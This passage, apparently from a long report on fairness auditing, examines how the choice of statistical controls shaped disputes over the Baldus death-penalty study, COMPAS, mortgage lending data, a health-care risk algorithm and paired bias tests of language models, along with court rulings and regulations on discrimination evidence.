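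Forrester thought it would be more rational to treat unknown facts as present. Chambers and colleagues reply that no expert on either side had recommended this, and that when Baldus tried it, the racial estimates changed by less than a percentage point. Baldus had also originally assumed that the victim was the same race as the defendant in the 62 or so cases where the victim's race was unknown. To test this, he treated the victims as black in the cases that ended in a death sentence and white in the others, and the race-of-victim effect was still highly significant.

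Woodworth's worst-case coding, which favoured the state, was a more demanding test. It reduced estimates of the disparity by at most 25%. Woodworth did not report its effect on the largest model, which had 230 variables. As an illustration, a 25% cut would lower that model's estimate from 6 points to 4.5 and, if the standard error stayed the same, raise its p-value to about .08. This suggests that poor records alone could have made the estimate statistically insignificant, though three-quarters of the disparity would have remained.

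Baldus reported that worst-case coding did not affect the 39-variable model. Forrester was right to discount this test, because only five of the 39 covariates had more than 100 unknown entries. The model also omitted remorse, so the test could not measure the effect of coding remorse differently.

### Sensitivity analysis for fairness audits

Auditors of machine learning systems also face omitted factors, but they often need to test a fairness measure instead of a regression coefficient. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Checking this requires a causal model of how group membership affects the person's other characteristics, and an unmeasured common cause can make that model wrong.

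Their method sets a limit on how strongly the unmeasured causes can be correlated. Within this limit, it searches for the largest difference between the predictions of a system built on the original causal model and those of one that allows for the correlation. If that difference is small, confounding up to the limit would do little to weaken the fairness claim. The method assumes that each characteristic is a function of its known causes plus a separate error term, which may not hold for data such as credit histories.

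In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) studied whether high-risk patients of different races were equally likely to receive treatment. Doctors see symptoms that are not recorded, so risk estimated from treated and untreated patients can be wrong. The researchers therefore used data from before the treatment existed, when doctors' decisions about who received it could not have distorted the link between patients' characteristics and their outcomes. They then calculated the range of possible treatment rates among high-risk patients in each group.

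They applied this to Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, and found a racial inequity that hidden factors as strong as important recorded covariates could not explain. An E-value alone does not include this comparison with recorded covariates. The method depends on having suitable earlier data and on the relationship between patients' characteristics and risk staying the same after the drug arrived. A lender that has always screened its borrowers has no comparable earlier period.

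*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), by Jake Fawkes and colleagues, covers other faults besides omitted covariates, such as biased outcome labels and missing groups of people. It lets an auditor specify several faults at once and calculates the best and worst values that a fairness measure could take. Across 14 standard datasets, even small faults often made the assessments uninformative. Two modest faults can also have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, so testing them one at a time can understate the uncertainty.

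### Controls that should not be there

All these methods take the analyst's chosen covariates as given and calculate how much one more could change the estimate. They cannot detect included-variable bias, which comes from a covariate already in the model. In the study of New York police stops, the odds ratio for frisking black pedestrians was about 1.2 after controlling for every recorded covariate and 2.0 after controlling only for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon. With the square-root correction, the E-values are about 1.4 and 2.2. An auditor who saw only the lower E-value would call the disparity fragile, even though that value was lower because the model controlled for officers' vague reasons for suspicion.

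A tainted control can make a regression look more reliable. Suppose ratings from biased supervisors predict promotions very well. Adding the ratings removes part of the gap between men and women, but it also reduces the unexplained variation, which can shrink the standard error. If the standard error shrinks proportionately more than the gap, the t-value and the robustness value rise. The remaining gap then seems harder to explain by an omitted factor, even though the estimate leaves out part of the discrimination.

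The methods also treat every omitted variable as a possible alternative explanation. If the auditor had deliberately left out the ratings, the ratings might easily exceed the threshold for explaining the gap, but that would not count against the finding. The same is true of a mediator such as the prosecutor's decision to seek a death sentence.

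## How disputed controls changed published audits of AI systems

### COMPAS and the control for later arrests

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The program scores people from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained two years of scores from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. Their main regression covered 6,172 defendants scored before trial, including 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants.

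COMPAS rated 58% of black defendants and 33% of white defendants as medium or high risk, a raw disparity of 24.5 percentage points and a raw odds ratio of 2.7. ProPublica ran a logistic regression that controlled for sex, age, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the defendant had a new arrest within two years. The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.6.

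ProPublica reported this as "45 percent more likely", and its coefficients reproduce that figure for one kind of defendant. A white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest had a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. A black man in the same age group with the same record had a 25.9% chance, which is 1.45 times as high. If the white defendant's chance were 50%, the same odds ratio would give a comparable black defendant a 62% chance, which is only 1.23 times as high.

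Controlling for later arrests is unusual, because an arrest cannot influence a score the program has already produced. ProPublica did so because black defendants had more new arrests (52% against 39%) and it wanted to compare people who went on to have the same record. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp objected in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the reporters seemed to have confused their independent and dependent variables.

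The three researchers reversed the regression, using the same data but making rearrest the outcome and the COMPAS score a control. With only age and sex held constant, the odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Adding the score reduced the odds ratio to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that a given score corresponded to roughly the same risk for both groups and that the data showed no racial bias.

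The counts that they published show both results side by side.

| Share of defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 22% | 42% |
| Medium or high score, among those with a new arrest | 50% | 72% |
| New arrest, among those with a low score | 29% | 35% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 59% | 65% |

The gaps are about 20 points when controlling for later arrests and about 6 points when controlling for the score. Both sides calculated correctly. Suppose that 30% of people with a low score and 60% of people with a high score are later arrested, whatever their group. Group A has 70 low scores and 30 high ones, while group B has 40 low and 60 high. Among people who are not arrested, 20% of group A and 46% of group B have high scores. A regression would therefore show a large gap in scores between the groups if it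 controlled for arrests, but no gap in arrests if it controlled for the score.

The right comparison depends on whose question the audit is meant to answer. A judge needs to know what a score of 7 implies, and there the evidence supports Flores and colleagues. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to get a high score anyway, and this was almost twice as likely for black defendants as for white defendants. Both comparisons also use arrests to measure offending, which is unfair if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct.

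Flores and colleagues also criticised ProPublica for combining medium and high scores. If only high scores count as risky, the share of defendants with no new arrest who are labelled risky falls to 5% for white defendants and 14% for black defendants. The gap between these rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio of the black rate to the white rate rises from 1.9 to 2.9, so the objection weakens the case against COMPAS only if disparity is measured as a gap.

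### Age in bands, lines and curves

The published formula for COMPAS adds up a defendant's age, age at first arrest and several scales built from a questionnaire. It does not include race, so an auditor who controlled correctly for every input would find no effect of race. ProPublica's odds ratio of 1.6 for race must therefore come from inputs that ProPublica lacked, such as answers about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, or from inputs that it had but modelled badly.

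Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argued that ProPublica had modelled age badly. They worked with the raw score, which COMPAS converts to the 1-to-10 scale, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Find the lowest raw score at each age. These scores should belong to people with no record and no other risk factors, so they show what age contributes on its own.
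2. Fit a curve to them. The score fell by 0.056 points per year of age up to about 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that.
3. Subtract the curve from everybody's score.
4. Predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race.

Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, had described the program's dependence on age as linear. The company's later response to the paper suggested that the program may indeed transform age before using it.

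Rudin and colleagues wrote that ProPublica had also assumed a straight line. ProPublica's published regression instead puts age into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. But bands can cause the same problem. The median age was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in the middle band, so the regression makes no adjustment for the difference between them. On the fitted curve, a 27-year-old's score is 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old's because of age alone. The race coefficient therefore probably includes some of the effect of youth.

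Their evidence that race mattered little is weaker. In the linear version of the fourth step, adding race reduced the typical prediction error only from 0.572 to 0.562 points, and the more flexible models gave similarly small improvements. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history. But a small gain in accuracy can go with a meaningful gap between groups. With two groups of similar size, this improvement corresponds to an average difference of about 0.2 points, the same as the effect of being almost four years younger for a defendant under 33.

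When Rudin and colleagues ran a regression like ProPublica's on slightly modified data, the race coefficient was again large and significant. Their analysis gives good reason to distrust the size of that coefficient but does not provide a corrected estimate. Entering age year by year in the original regression would be a more direct test.

They also tested a rule that uses only age and predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Among people with no new arrest, the share wrongly flagged was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. The rule would therefore be unfair by ProPublica's comparison of error rates, but ProPublica's regression held age constant as a legitimate difference. ProPublica used both standards without choosing between them.

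### Mortgages and the missing credit scores

US lenders must report their mortgage applications to the government, which publishes most of the data. For years, the industry dismissed studies of these records because the records lacked the applicant's debts relative to income, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and the credit score. In 2019 the government began releasing the first two. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021), a study for the news organisation The Markup, tested whether these two measures would explain the racial gap.

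The analysis covered 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional loans (those without government insurance) to buy a home that the applicant would live in. It included only applications that ended in a loan or a denial. The logistic regression included race and 16 controls, among them income, property value, both of the newly released ratios, and the type and size of the lender. The odds ratio for denial, relative to white applicants, was 1.8 for black applicants, 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

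In the raw data, 61% of black applicants and about 75% of white applicants received a conventional loan. Those rates evidently include withdrawn applications, so a raw odds ratio calculated from them wouldn't be comparable to the 1.8.

Martinez describes the odds ratios as "times as likely", as the Supreme Court did with the Baldus study's 4.3. This wording is only slightly misleading for race, but it is badly misleading for debt. The article says that applicants with the heaviest debts were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with healthy finances. If lenders refused 5% of applicants with healthy finances, 46 times that rate would be an impossible 230%. An odds ratio of 45.6 would mean a denial rate of about 71% for the applicants with the heaviest debts.

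Lenders objected that The Markup's analysis used too few controls. In *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending*, the Mortgage Bankers Association complained that the analysis ignored credit scores and credit history, and that it excluded government-backed loans, which serve many borrowers with low scores and small down payments. Two of the lenders with the widest gaps said their own analyses contradicted the findings, though one gave no specifics.

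Martinez replied that lenders already give the scores to the government, which withholds them from the public to protect applicants' privacy. The federal consumer finance regulator, which can see the scores, had found higher denial rates for people of colour even at equal credit scores. But the lenders had a point, because leaving the scores out would exaggerate the effect of race. Lenders rely on them, and among standard conventional loans the median score was 35 points lower for black applicants than for white ones.

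The list of controls was arguably also too long, because it included the white share of the population in the property's area, which is a proxy for the applicant's race. If lenders treated black neighbourhoods worse, controlling for this share would hide some of the disparity.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, economists at the Federal Reserve, had access to the withheld scores. Their 2024 paper, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. They could also see the recommendations from automated underwriting, the software that government mortgage programmes use to judge whether a loan is acceptable. The software is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, and lenders can overrule it. The table gives the gaps in denial rates relative to white applicants, in percentage points.

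| Held constant | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3.1 |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Recommendation, credit score, debts, loan-to-value ratio, income, county, lender and others | 2 | 1 |

The controls accounted for more than three-quarters of the gap for black applicants. At the 8% white denial rate in the Federal Reserve data, The Markup's odds ratio of 1.8 would mean a 13.5% denial rate for similar black applicants, a gap of about 5.5 points instead of 2. The economists' sample also included refinancing and government-backed loans, but they found gaps of roughly similar size across loan programmes and purposes. The missing credit information is therefore a more likely explanation for the difference than the sample. The same finding suggests that leaving out government-backed loans was a lesser problem.

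Bhutta and colleagues then used the software's recommendations to test whether even these controls were enough. The software does not use race, so any racial gap in its recommendations that remains after controlling for the recorded facts must reflect information, such as savings, that the software used and the researchers lacked. Black applicants were 1.5 percentage points less likely than similar white applicants to get a favourable recommendation. The gap was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so this test gives little reason to think that unobserved risk explains the extra denials in those groups.

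A second test compared the 100 largest lenders. The researchers measured each one's strictness by how often it refused white applicants with given characteristics. Stricter lenders had larger racial gaps, and the least strict had gaps near zero. The researchers take this as a sign that strict lenders apply tougher standards to unrecorded risks, on which minority applicants do worse.

The pattern has another possible cause. Suppose every lender discriminates to the same degree, with an odds ratio of 1.5. A lender that refuses 2% of white applicants would have a gap of 1 point, and one that refuses 10% would have a gap of more than 4. Strictness and the racial gap would rise together without any hidden difference in risk. The stricter lenders' loans did perform better than the recorded facts predicted, which supports the economists' explanation but doesn't exclude the alternative. When Bhutta,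 Hizmo and Ringo (2025) published the study in the *Journal of Finance* under the same title, they claimed only that unobserved factors explain at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 points.

*When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025), from the consultancy Cornerstone Research, argues that even the confidential data lack important controls, such as past bankruptcies and how promptly an applicant responds to requests for information. It also notes that an earlier version of the Federal Reserve study had an R-squared of only 39.8%. As in the Georgia case, a low R-squared does not show that the estimate for race is biased.

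An applicant's responsiveness would be a risky control. Lenders in the Federal Reserve data often attributed the extra denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify, and Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that some applicants may have received less help with the paperwork. They cite research in which minority applicants completed more applications with a minority loan officer. If lenders help white applicants more, an auditor who controls for responsiveness would attribute the effects of unequal service to the applicants themselves.

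The economists also asked only whether lenders treat people with the same recorded risk differently because of race. They left open whether credit scores reflect earlier discrimination, such as in jobs, and whether lenders' strict standards are justified when the government carries most of the risk. Someone who rejects credit scores as a legitimate control could accept every number in the study and still regard much of the 9-point gap as unfair.

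### Patients with equal costs and unequal illness

Hospitals use software to select patients with complex needs for extra-care programmes. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, audited one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Their data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score for every year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

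The raw figures favoured black patients. Their average score was at the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th for white patients. They contributed 12% of the yearly records but made up 18% of the people in the programme, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times the white rate. An audit that compared only selection rates, like the one New York requires for hiring tools, would have found no disadvantage for black patients.

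But black patients were also sicker, with 1.9 active chronic conditions on average against 1.2. The researchers therefore compared patients with the same score. Let R be the risk score and Y a measure of health. Their test for the absence of bias was:

average Y among black patients with score R = average Y among white patients with score R

The software failed the audit because black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26%.

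The cause was that the designers had the software predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the need for care. The health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients because black patients had less access to treatment. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per condition on white patients and $1,500 on black patients. A white patient with three conditions and a black patient with four each cost $6,000, so software that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score.

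If an auditor regressed these scores on race, the coefficient would be zero with actual cost as the control, but black patients would have lower scores if the control were the number of conditions. Actual cost already reflects unequal access to care, though it is a tempting control because it predicts the score so well.

The software's stated goal was to identify complex health needs, and for that goal the auditor should hold illness equal. A hospital could defend cost as the right standard if the programme's purpose were to save money, and such programmes do aim to cut costs. The count of conditions is also a flawed measure, because it gives mild and serious illnesses the same weight and relies on diagnoses. Patients with poor access to doctors may have undiagnosed illnesses, in which case the count understates how sick the black patients were. Laboratory results are less affected by this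 problem, and they also showed that black patients were sicker, with higher average blood pressure and higher levels of a blood marker for diabetes.

To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

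After the audit, the software's manufacturer confirmed the finding in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Access to the software's inputs, predictions and outcomes made this change possible. The auditors of COMPAS lacked most of the questionnaire answers, and much of the dispute over their audit was about what those answers might explain.

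### Paired tests of language models

An auditor who can run an AI system has an alternative to regression. A paired test submits the same application twice and changes only a marker of group membership, such as the applicant's name or stated race. The two versions are identical in every other respect, so the auditor has no confounders to control for. With f as the system's decision, xᵢ as the rest of application i, and n applications, the result is:

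effect of the marker = (1/n) × Σ [ f(xᵢ, A) − f(xᵢ, B) ]

Pairing also makes the test more precise. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 applications twice, approving 620 with a white-sounding name and 600 with a black-sounding name. It approves 50 applications only with the white-sounding name and 30 only with the black-sounding name. If the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur about 3% of the time. With two separate groups of 1,000 applicants and the same approval rates, a gap of at least two percentage points would occur by chance about 36% of the time. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor should run each version several times.

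Donald Bowen and colleagues applied this method to mortgages, according to their summary, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. They took real loan applications, changed the applicant's race and credit score, and asked language models for a decision. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Because the researchers set the credit scores themselves, the lenders' usual objection about missing scores does not apply. They also found that the disparities could be removed, and that telling the model to make unbiased decisions was enough to equalise approvals.

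Tests in hiring have given conflicting results. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had several models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave black men lower scores. The differences would change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

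In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added realistic details to hiring prompts, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of black over white candidates and women over men. Instructions not to discriminate, which had worked with simple prompts, failed with the realistic ones.

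A paired test thus removes the argument over covariates, but the auditor still has to pick the prompt, the applications and the names, and varying them can change the result. An employer learns most from a test that uses its own prompt and its own applicants. The test also needs to be repeated with each new model. The systems in these hiring studies, such as GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

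The main weakness of paired tests is that they cannot detect disparities that arise through inputs other than the marker. Suppose a CV screener does not use names but gives 10 points for an unbroken work history, which 80% of men and 60% of women have. Women would score 2 points lower on average, yet swapping the names would not change any scores. In effect, a paired test treats every input except the marker as legitimate, much like a kitchen-sink regression. The mortgage experiment can show that a model penalises black applicants with a given credit score, but not whether the model gives credit scores too much weight.

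Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus also argue that experiments that vary names can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. Their article is reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Such experiments can also overstate the effect of race, because an employer or a model may infer social class or age from a name.

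An auditor can change other details besides the name. Karvonen and Marks found that models also inferred candidates' race from the colleges they had attended, and became biased as a result. Changing the college along with the name would measure this bias, but only if the two colleges were equally good evidence of ability. To choose which details to change together, the auditor must therefore decide again which covariates are legitimate. Where outcomes are available, the auditor can also run a risk-adjusted regression on real applicants.

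### The covariate that decided each audit

The last two rows list what the auditors kept fixed or varied in the experiment, since a paired test has no regression covariates.

| Audit | Deciding covariate or choice | Result with one choice | Result with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: ProPublica and Flores and colleagues | Later arrests or the risk score | With later arrests and other facts held equal, black defendants' odds of a medium or high score were 1.6 times as high | With the score, age and sex held equal, their odds of a new arrest were 1.09 times as high, which was not significant |
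| COMPAS: Rudin and colleagues | Age, in bands or as a curve | With three age bands, the odds ratio was 1.6 | After subtracting a curve for age, race did little to improve predictions of the raw score |
| Mortgages: Martinez and Bhutta and colleagues | Credit score and automated recommendation | Without them, the odds ratio for black applicants was 1.8, or about 5.5 points at a white denial rate of 8% | With them, the gap was 2 points |
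| Health care: Obermeyer and colleagues | Cost or illness | Software that predicts cost accurately looks fair at equal cost | Black patients with the same score had 26% more chronic conditions |
| Language models in lending: Bowen and colleagues | All inputs other than race | On identical applications, models refused black applicants more often | Gaps that arise through credit scores and other inputs remain unmeasured |
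| Language models in hiring: Karvonen and Marks | Amount of context in the prompt | With simple prompts, instructions not to discriminate removed the bias | With realistic prompts, interview rates differed by up to 12% |

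## What courts, regulators and readers need to be shown

Three federal courts ruled on McCleskey's claim between 1984 and 1987, but only the first decided whether Baldus had chosen the right covariates.

### How the courts judged the Baldus controls

Forrester began with rules from employment cases. The side that offers a regression must show that it includes all the major variables likely to affect the outcome, and that whatever it leaves out is random and unrelated to the variables it includes. Someone must also confirm that the model resembles the real decision, for example by testifying about what the decision-makers consider. Forrester took this last requirement from an earlier case, which had quoted a book that Baldus co-wrote.

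Forrester reasoned that any model without all 230 of Baldus's variables might give an incomplete picture, because Baldus had expected them to explain who received a death sentence. He held this against the 39-variable model, which he called "by no means acceptable", and nearly all the others. He gave no weight to stepwise models, because a computer had picked the covariates without regard to their meaning. He also dismissed two exhibits on prosecutors and juries. At the hearing he had thought one of the models in these exhibits partly reliable, but he later found in a technical appendix that it controlled for only eleven background variables.

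That left the models with 230 and 250 variables, and Forrester found fault with these too. Their data came from parole files written after conviction, which contained more than a prosecutor would have known when deciding whether to accept a plea. The 230-variable model also had an R-squared below .5, which he considered too low to support an inference of discrimination. Baldus could hardly have met all these objections, because a short list of covariates omitted too much and a long one increased the overlap between variables, which Forrester also held against the study.

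The US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the district court's ruling on the death penalty claim in 1985, but for a different reason. The majority assumed that the study was valid and held that the disparity was too small to prove intentional discrimination or an arbitrary system. Judge Paul Roney, writing for the majority, misread the size of that disparity when he wrote that a white-victim crime was "6% more likely" to lead to a death sentence. The study estimated an increase of 6 percentage points, which more than doubled the rate.

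Roney also compared Baldus's odds ratio of 4.3 with one of about 4.8 from a study of Florida. The Supreme Court had already turned away prisoners who relied on the Florida study, so he concluded that a similar figure from Georgia could not be enough. But odds ratios depend on which covariates are in the model, and the two studies used different ones, so the figures don't show which state had the larger disparity.

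The US Supreme Court ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four in 1987. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, assumed that the study was statistically valid but said it could show only a risk that race had entered some decisions. The Court had accepted regressions in employment cases, but Powell thought sentencing was different. He reasoned that an employer judges everyone by the requirements of a job, so an unexplained gap can reveal the employer's policy. The Georgia figures combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, each unique and free to consider almost anything about the defendant.

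A model that screens 100,000 applicants applies one policy to all of them, so it resembles the employer in Justice Powell's comparison more than Georgia's many separate juries. His reasoning would support using statistics to challenge such a system, although a constitutional claim would still require proof of intent.

### The dissents

Justice William Brennan argued that the Constitution forbids an unacceptable risk that race will influence a death sentence, even if nobody can prove that it decided a particular case. *Inferring and Explaining* quotes him as saying that an honest lawyer would have had to tell McCleskey that few details of the crime mattered more than the fact that the victim was white.

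Judge Frank Johnson, who dissented in the Eleventh Circuit, gave the fuller defence of Baldus's methods. He argued that a court rejecting a study must explain how each flaw weakens the conclusion, not just list the flaws. Coding errors, for example, matter little if they are as likely to shrink the race-of-victim effect as to inflate it. Johnson also rejected the preference for models with the most variables, writing that beyond a certain point new variables overlap with existing ones and distort or suppress their effects. He noted that Baldus considered the 39-variable model the best.

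Judge Thomas Clark relied on simpler figures. He reproduced a version of Baldus's eight-level table that also covered white defendants. In cases with white victims at the five middle levels, 27 of 71 black defendants received a death sentence, compared with 26 of 159 white defendants. The rate was higher for black defendants at each of the five levels.

The majority treated every difference the study left unrecorded as a possible innocent explanation, and complained that it ignored defendants' looks, personality, clothes and demeanour. Clark answered this too, pointing out that such differences often mask racial prejudice, whether or not anyone intends it. If jurors find black defendants less sympathetic because they are black, controlling for how sympathetic a defendant seemed would hide part of the discrimination.

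### Does a low R-squared make the estimate wrong?

Forrester confused R-squared with the share of cases that a model predicts correctly, and Powell repeated the mistake in a footnote. Only about 5% of the defendants received a death sentence, so a rule that never predicted a death sentence would be right about 95% of the time but have an R-squared of zero.

Johnson noticed the mistake but made another by describing R-squared as the share of the original racial gap that the variables explain. R-squared is the share of all the variation in sentences that the variables explain, including variation among defendants whose victims were of the same race.

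Forrester also made a better argument, that the unexplained half of the variation came either from chance and the unique facts of each case or from something systematic that the model had left out. Neither Baldus nor Woodworth believed that Georgia's system was random, so Forrester suspected an omission. But a systematic factor may be unrelated to the victim's race. For example, some prosecutors may have been much more persuasive than others. If the persuasive ones were spread evenly across white-victim and black-victim cases, leaving out their skill would lower R-squared without biasing the estimated effect of the victim's race.

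R-squared is a poor measure of bias. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, choosing by lottery within each group. A regression on group alone correctly gives a gap of 10 percentage points, but its R-squared is only 0.01.

Suppose a loan officer runs the lottery and writes down a recommendation, which the lender always follows. Adding the recommendation to the regression raises R-squared to 1, but it also cuts the gap to zero and so hides all the discrimination, which took place in the recommendation.

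Forrester's own opinion gives a reason not to rely on R-squared. He noted that a regression with enough variables can have a high R-squared and low p-values even when the data are known to be unrelated.

A low R-squared leaves room for a strong omitted factor, and the unexplained variation widens the margin of error. A sensitivity analysis is a useful response because it calculates how strong that factor would have to be to account for the result. Requiring an R-squared of at least .5 has no statistical basis, and its legal basis was weak too. Forrester cited an employment case against the University of Houston to support the view that a model explaining 52% or 53% of the variation was not very reliable. Johnson replied that the court in that case had declined to decide whether such a figure was too low, because neither side had argued the point.

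### Who has to show that an omitted variable matters

In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), black employees of North Carolina's Agricultural Extension Service sued over unequal pay. In their regressions, which controlled for education, job title and length of service, black employees earned $331 a year less than comparable white employees in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. An appeals court had rejected the regressions because they did not include every measurable variable thought to affect pay.

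The Supreme Court disagreed. In an opinion that all nine justices joined, Brennan wrote that leaving out variables normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, rather than whether a court may consider it. He accepted that some regressions might be too incomplete to be relevant. The employees had to show that discrimination was more likely than not, which is a lower standard than scientific certainty. Brennan also criticised the employer for listing other influences on pay without trying to show that accounting for them would remove the gap.

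*Bazemore* changed what opponents of a regression had to do. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva University*, a case about women's pay at a medical school, an appeals court told the trial judge in 1987 to reconsider the weight of the regression evidence in light of *Bazemore*. When the case returned in 1988, the appeals court held that an employer must show that the variables it wants to add would weaken the disparity. Under that rule, Georgia could not have relied on a list of facts missing from the 39-variable model. Its expert would have had to add those that were in the data and report the result.

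Forrester ruled two years before *Bazemore*, so he could not apply it. The social scientists who supported McCleskey cited the decision in their 1986 brief, but the Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid and never decided whether its covariates met the *Bazemore* standard.

A court may still find an incomplete regression unpersuasive despite *Bazemore*. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025) describes a 1988 case in which the US government accused the retailer Sears of discriminating against women in hiring. An appeals court upheld a finding that the government's regressions didn't reflect how Sears made its decisions and had no persuasive value. A central dispute was whether women were as interested as men in commission sales jobs, and the application records didn't measure that interest well.

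The two standards lead to opposite errors. Forrester's standard makes it easy to miss discrimination, because an opponent can always name another variable. *Bazemore* makes a false finding more likely when nobody recorded the decisive factor, since the accused party cannot test it either. *Bazemore* works best when the accused party has the missing data. A lender that objects to the absence of credit scores, for example, can usually add them. Nobody could add a reliable measure of remorse to the Georgia files, so either side could only estimate how much remorse would have to differ between the cases to explain the disparity.

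### What the rules let an auditor control for

New York City's Local Law 144 requires impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It uses no covariates and sets no passing score. The auditor may leave out of the results any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination in insurers' use of outside consumer data and algorithms. The law allows a disproportionate outcome if it does not exceed the reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses. The first regulation under the law took effect for life insurers in 2023. It requires them to test for unfair discrimination but does not prescribe a regression.

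A draft that Colorado's insurance division circulated in September 2023 was more specific. Life insurers would infer applicants' race from names and addresses, then run regressions on approvals and premiums. They could control for the type and size of the policy, age, sex and tobacco use, but not for health conditions. A statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would lead to further tests of individual variables. Such a short list of controls stops an insurer from explaining away a disparity with its own risk score, but it can also make the effect of a real difference in health look like an effect of race.

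US fair lending law has used two tests with different controls. A disparate treatment analysis controls for every factor the lender considers, apart from race and close substitutes for it. A disparate impact analysis controls only for factors the lender can justify. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the disparate impact test from Regulation B, the main rule on discrimination in lending. In January 2026 the housing department proposed withdrawing its own disparate impact rule.

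These changes matter a great deal for AI models because, if only disparate treatment counts, the auditor controls for all of the model's legitimate inputs. A model that never receives race will then pass almost automatically. But federal agencies cannot abolish disparate impact claims altogether. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, and some states have their own laws. A lender should check the current text of each rule before choosing its controls.

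European law, including the EU's AI Act, has no general list of permitted covariates. Under the EU's equality directives, a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage needs a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this approach to particular covariates in the 1989 Danfoss case on pay at a Danish company. An employer could reward length of service without special justification, but had to show that training or adaptability mattered for the employee's specific tasks. (A 2006 ruling allowed employees to challenge length of service too, if they could raise serious doubts about it.) The court also held that if women earned less on average under a pay system that was impossible to understand, the employer had to prove that the system was fair. Putting the burden of proof on whoever runs an opaque system would also suit many disputes over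 AI.

| Rule or test | What the auditor holds constant | A fair system may look biased if | A biased system may look fair if |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Local Law 144 | Nothing | One group has better relevant qualifications | Better qualifications offset worse treatment |
| Colorado's 2023 draft | Policy type and size, age, sex, tobacco use | The groups differ in health | The gap is below the threshold, or the insurer has few applicants |
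| US disparate treatment | Every factor the lender considers, except race and close substitutes | The lender used relevant facts missing from the data | The controls include tainted variables |
| US disparate impact and EU indirect discrimination | Only factors with a justification | A court rejects a factor that matters | A court accepts a tainted factor |

### What a report should show

Whichever rule applies, a reader can judge the controls only if the report provides five things, in this order.

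1. The question and the population. The report should identify the decision, the people who made it or the system that did, and the cases in the data. It should also identify anyone who dropped out at an earlier stage. The Eleventh Circuit described Baldus's sample as covering everyone indicted for murder, although it covered only people convicted of murder or manslaughter. If this item is missing, an earlier biased decision may have determined who is in the data.

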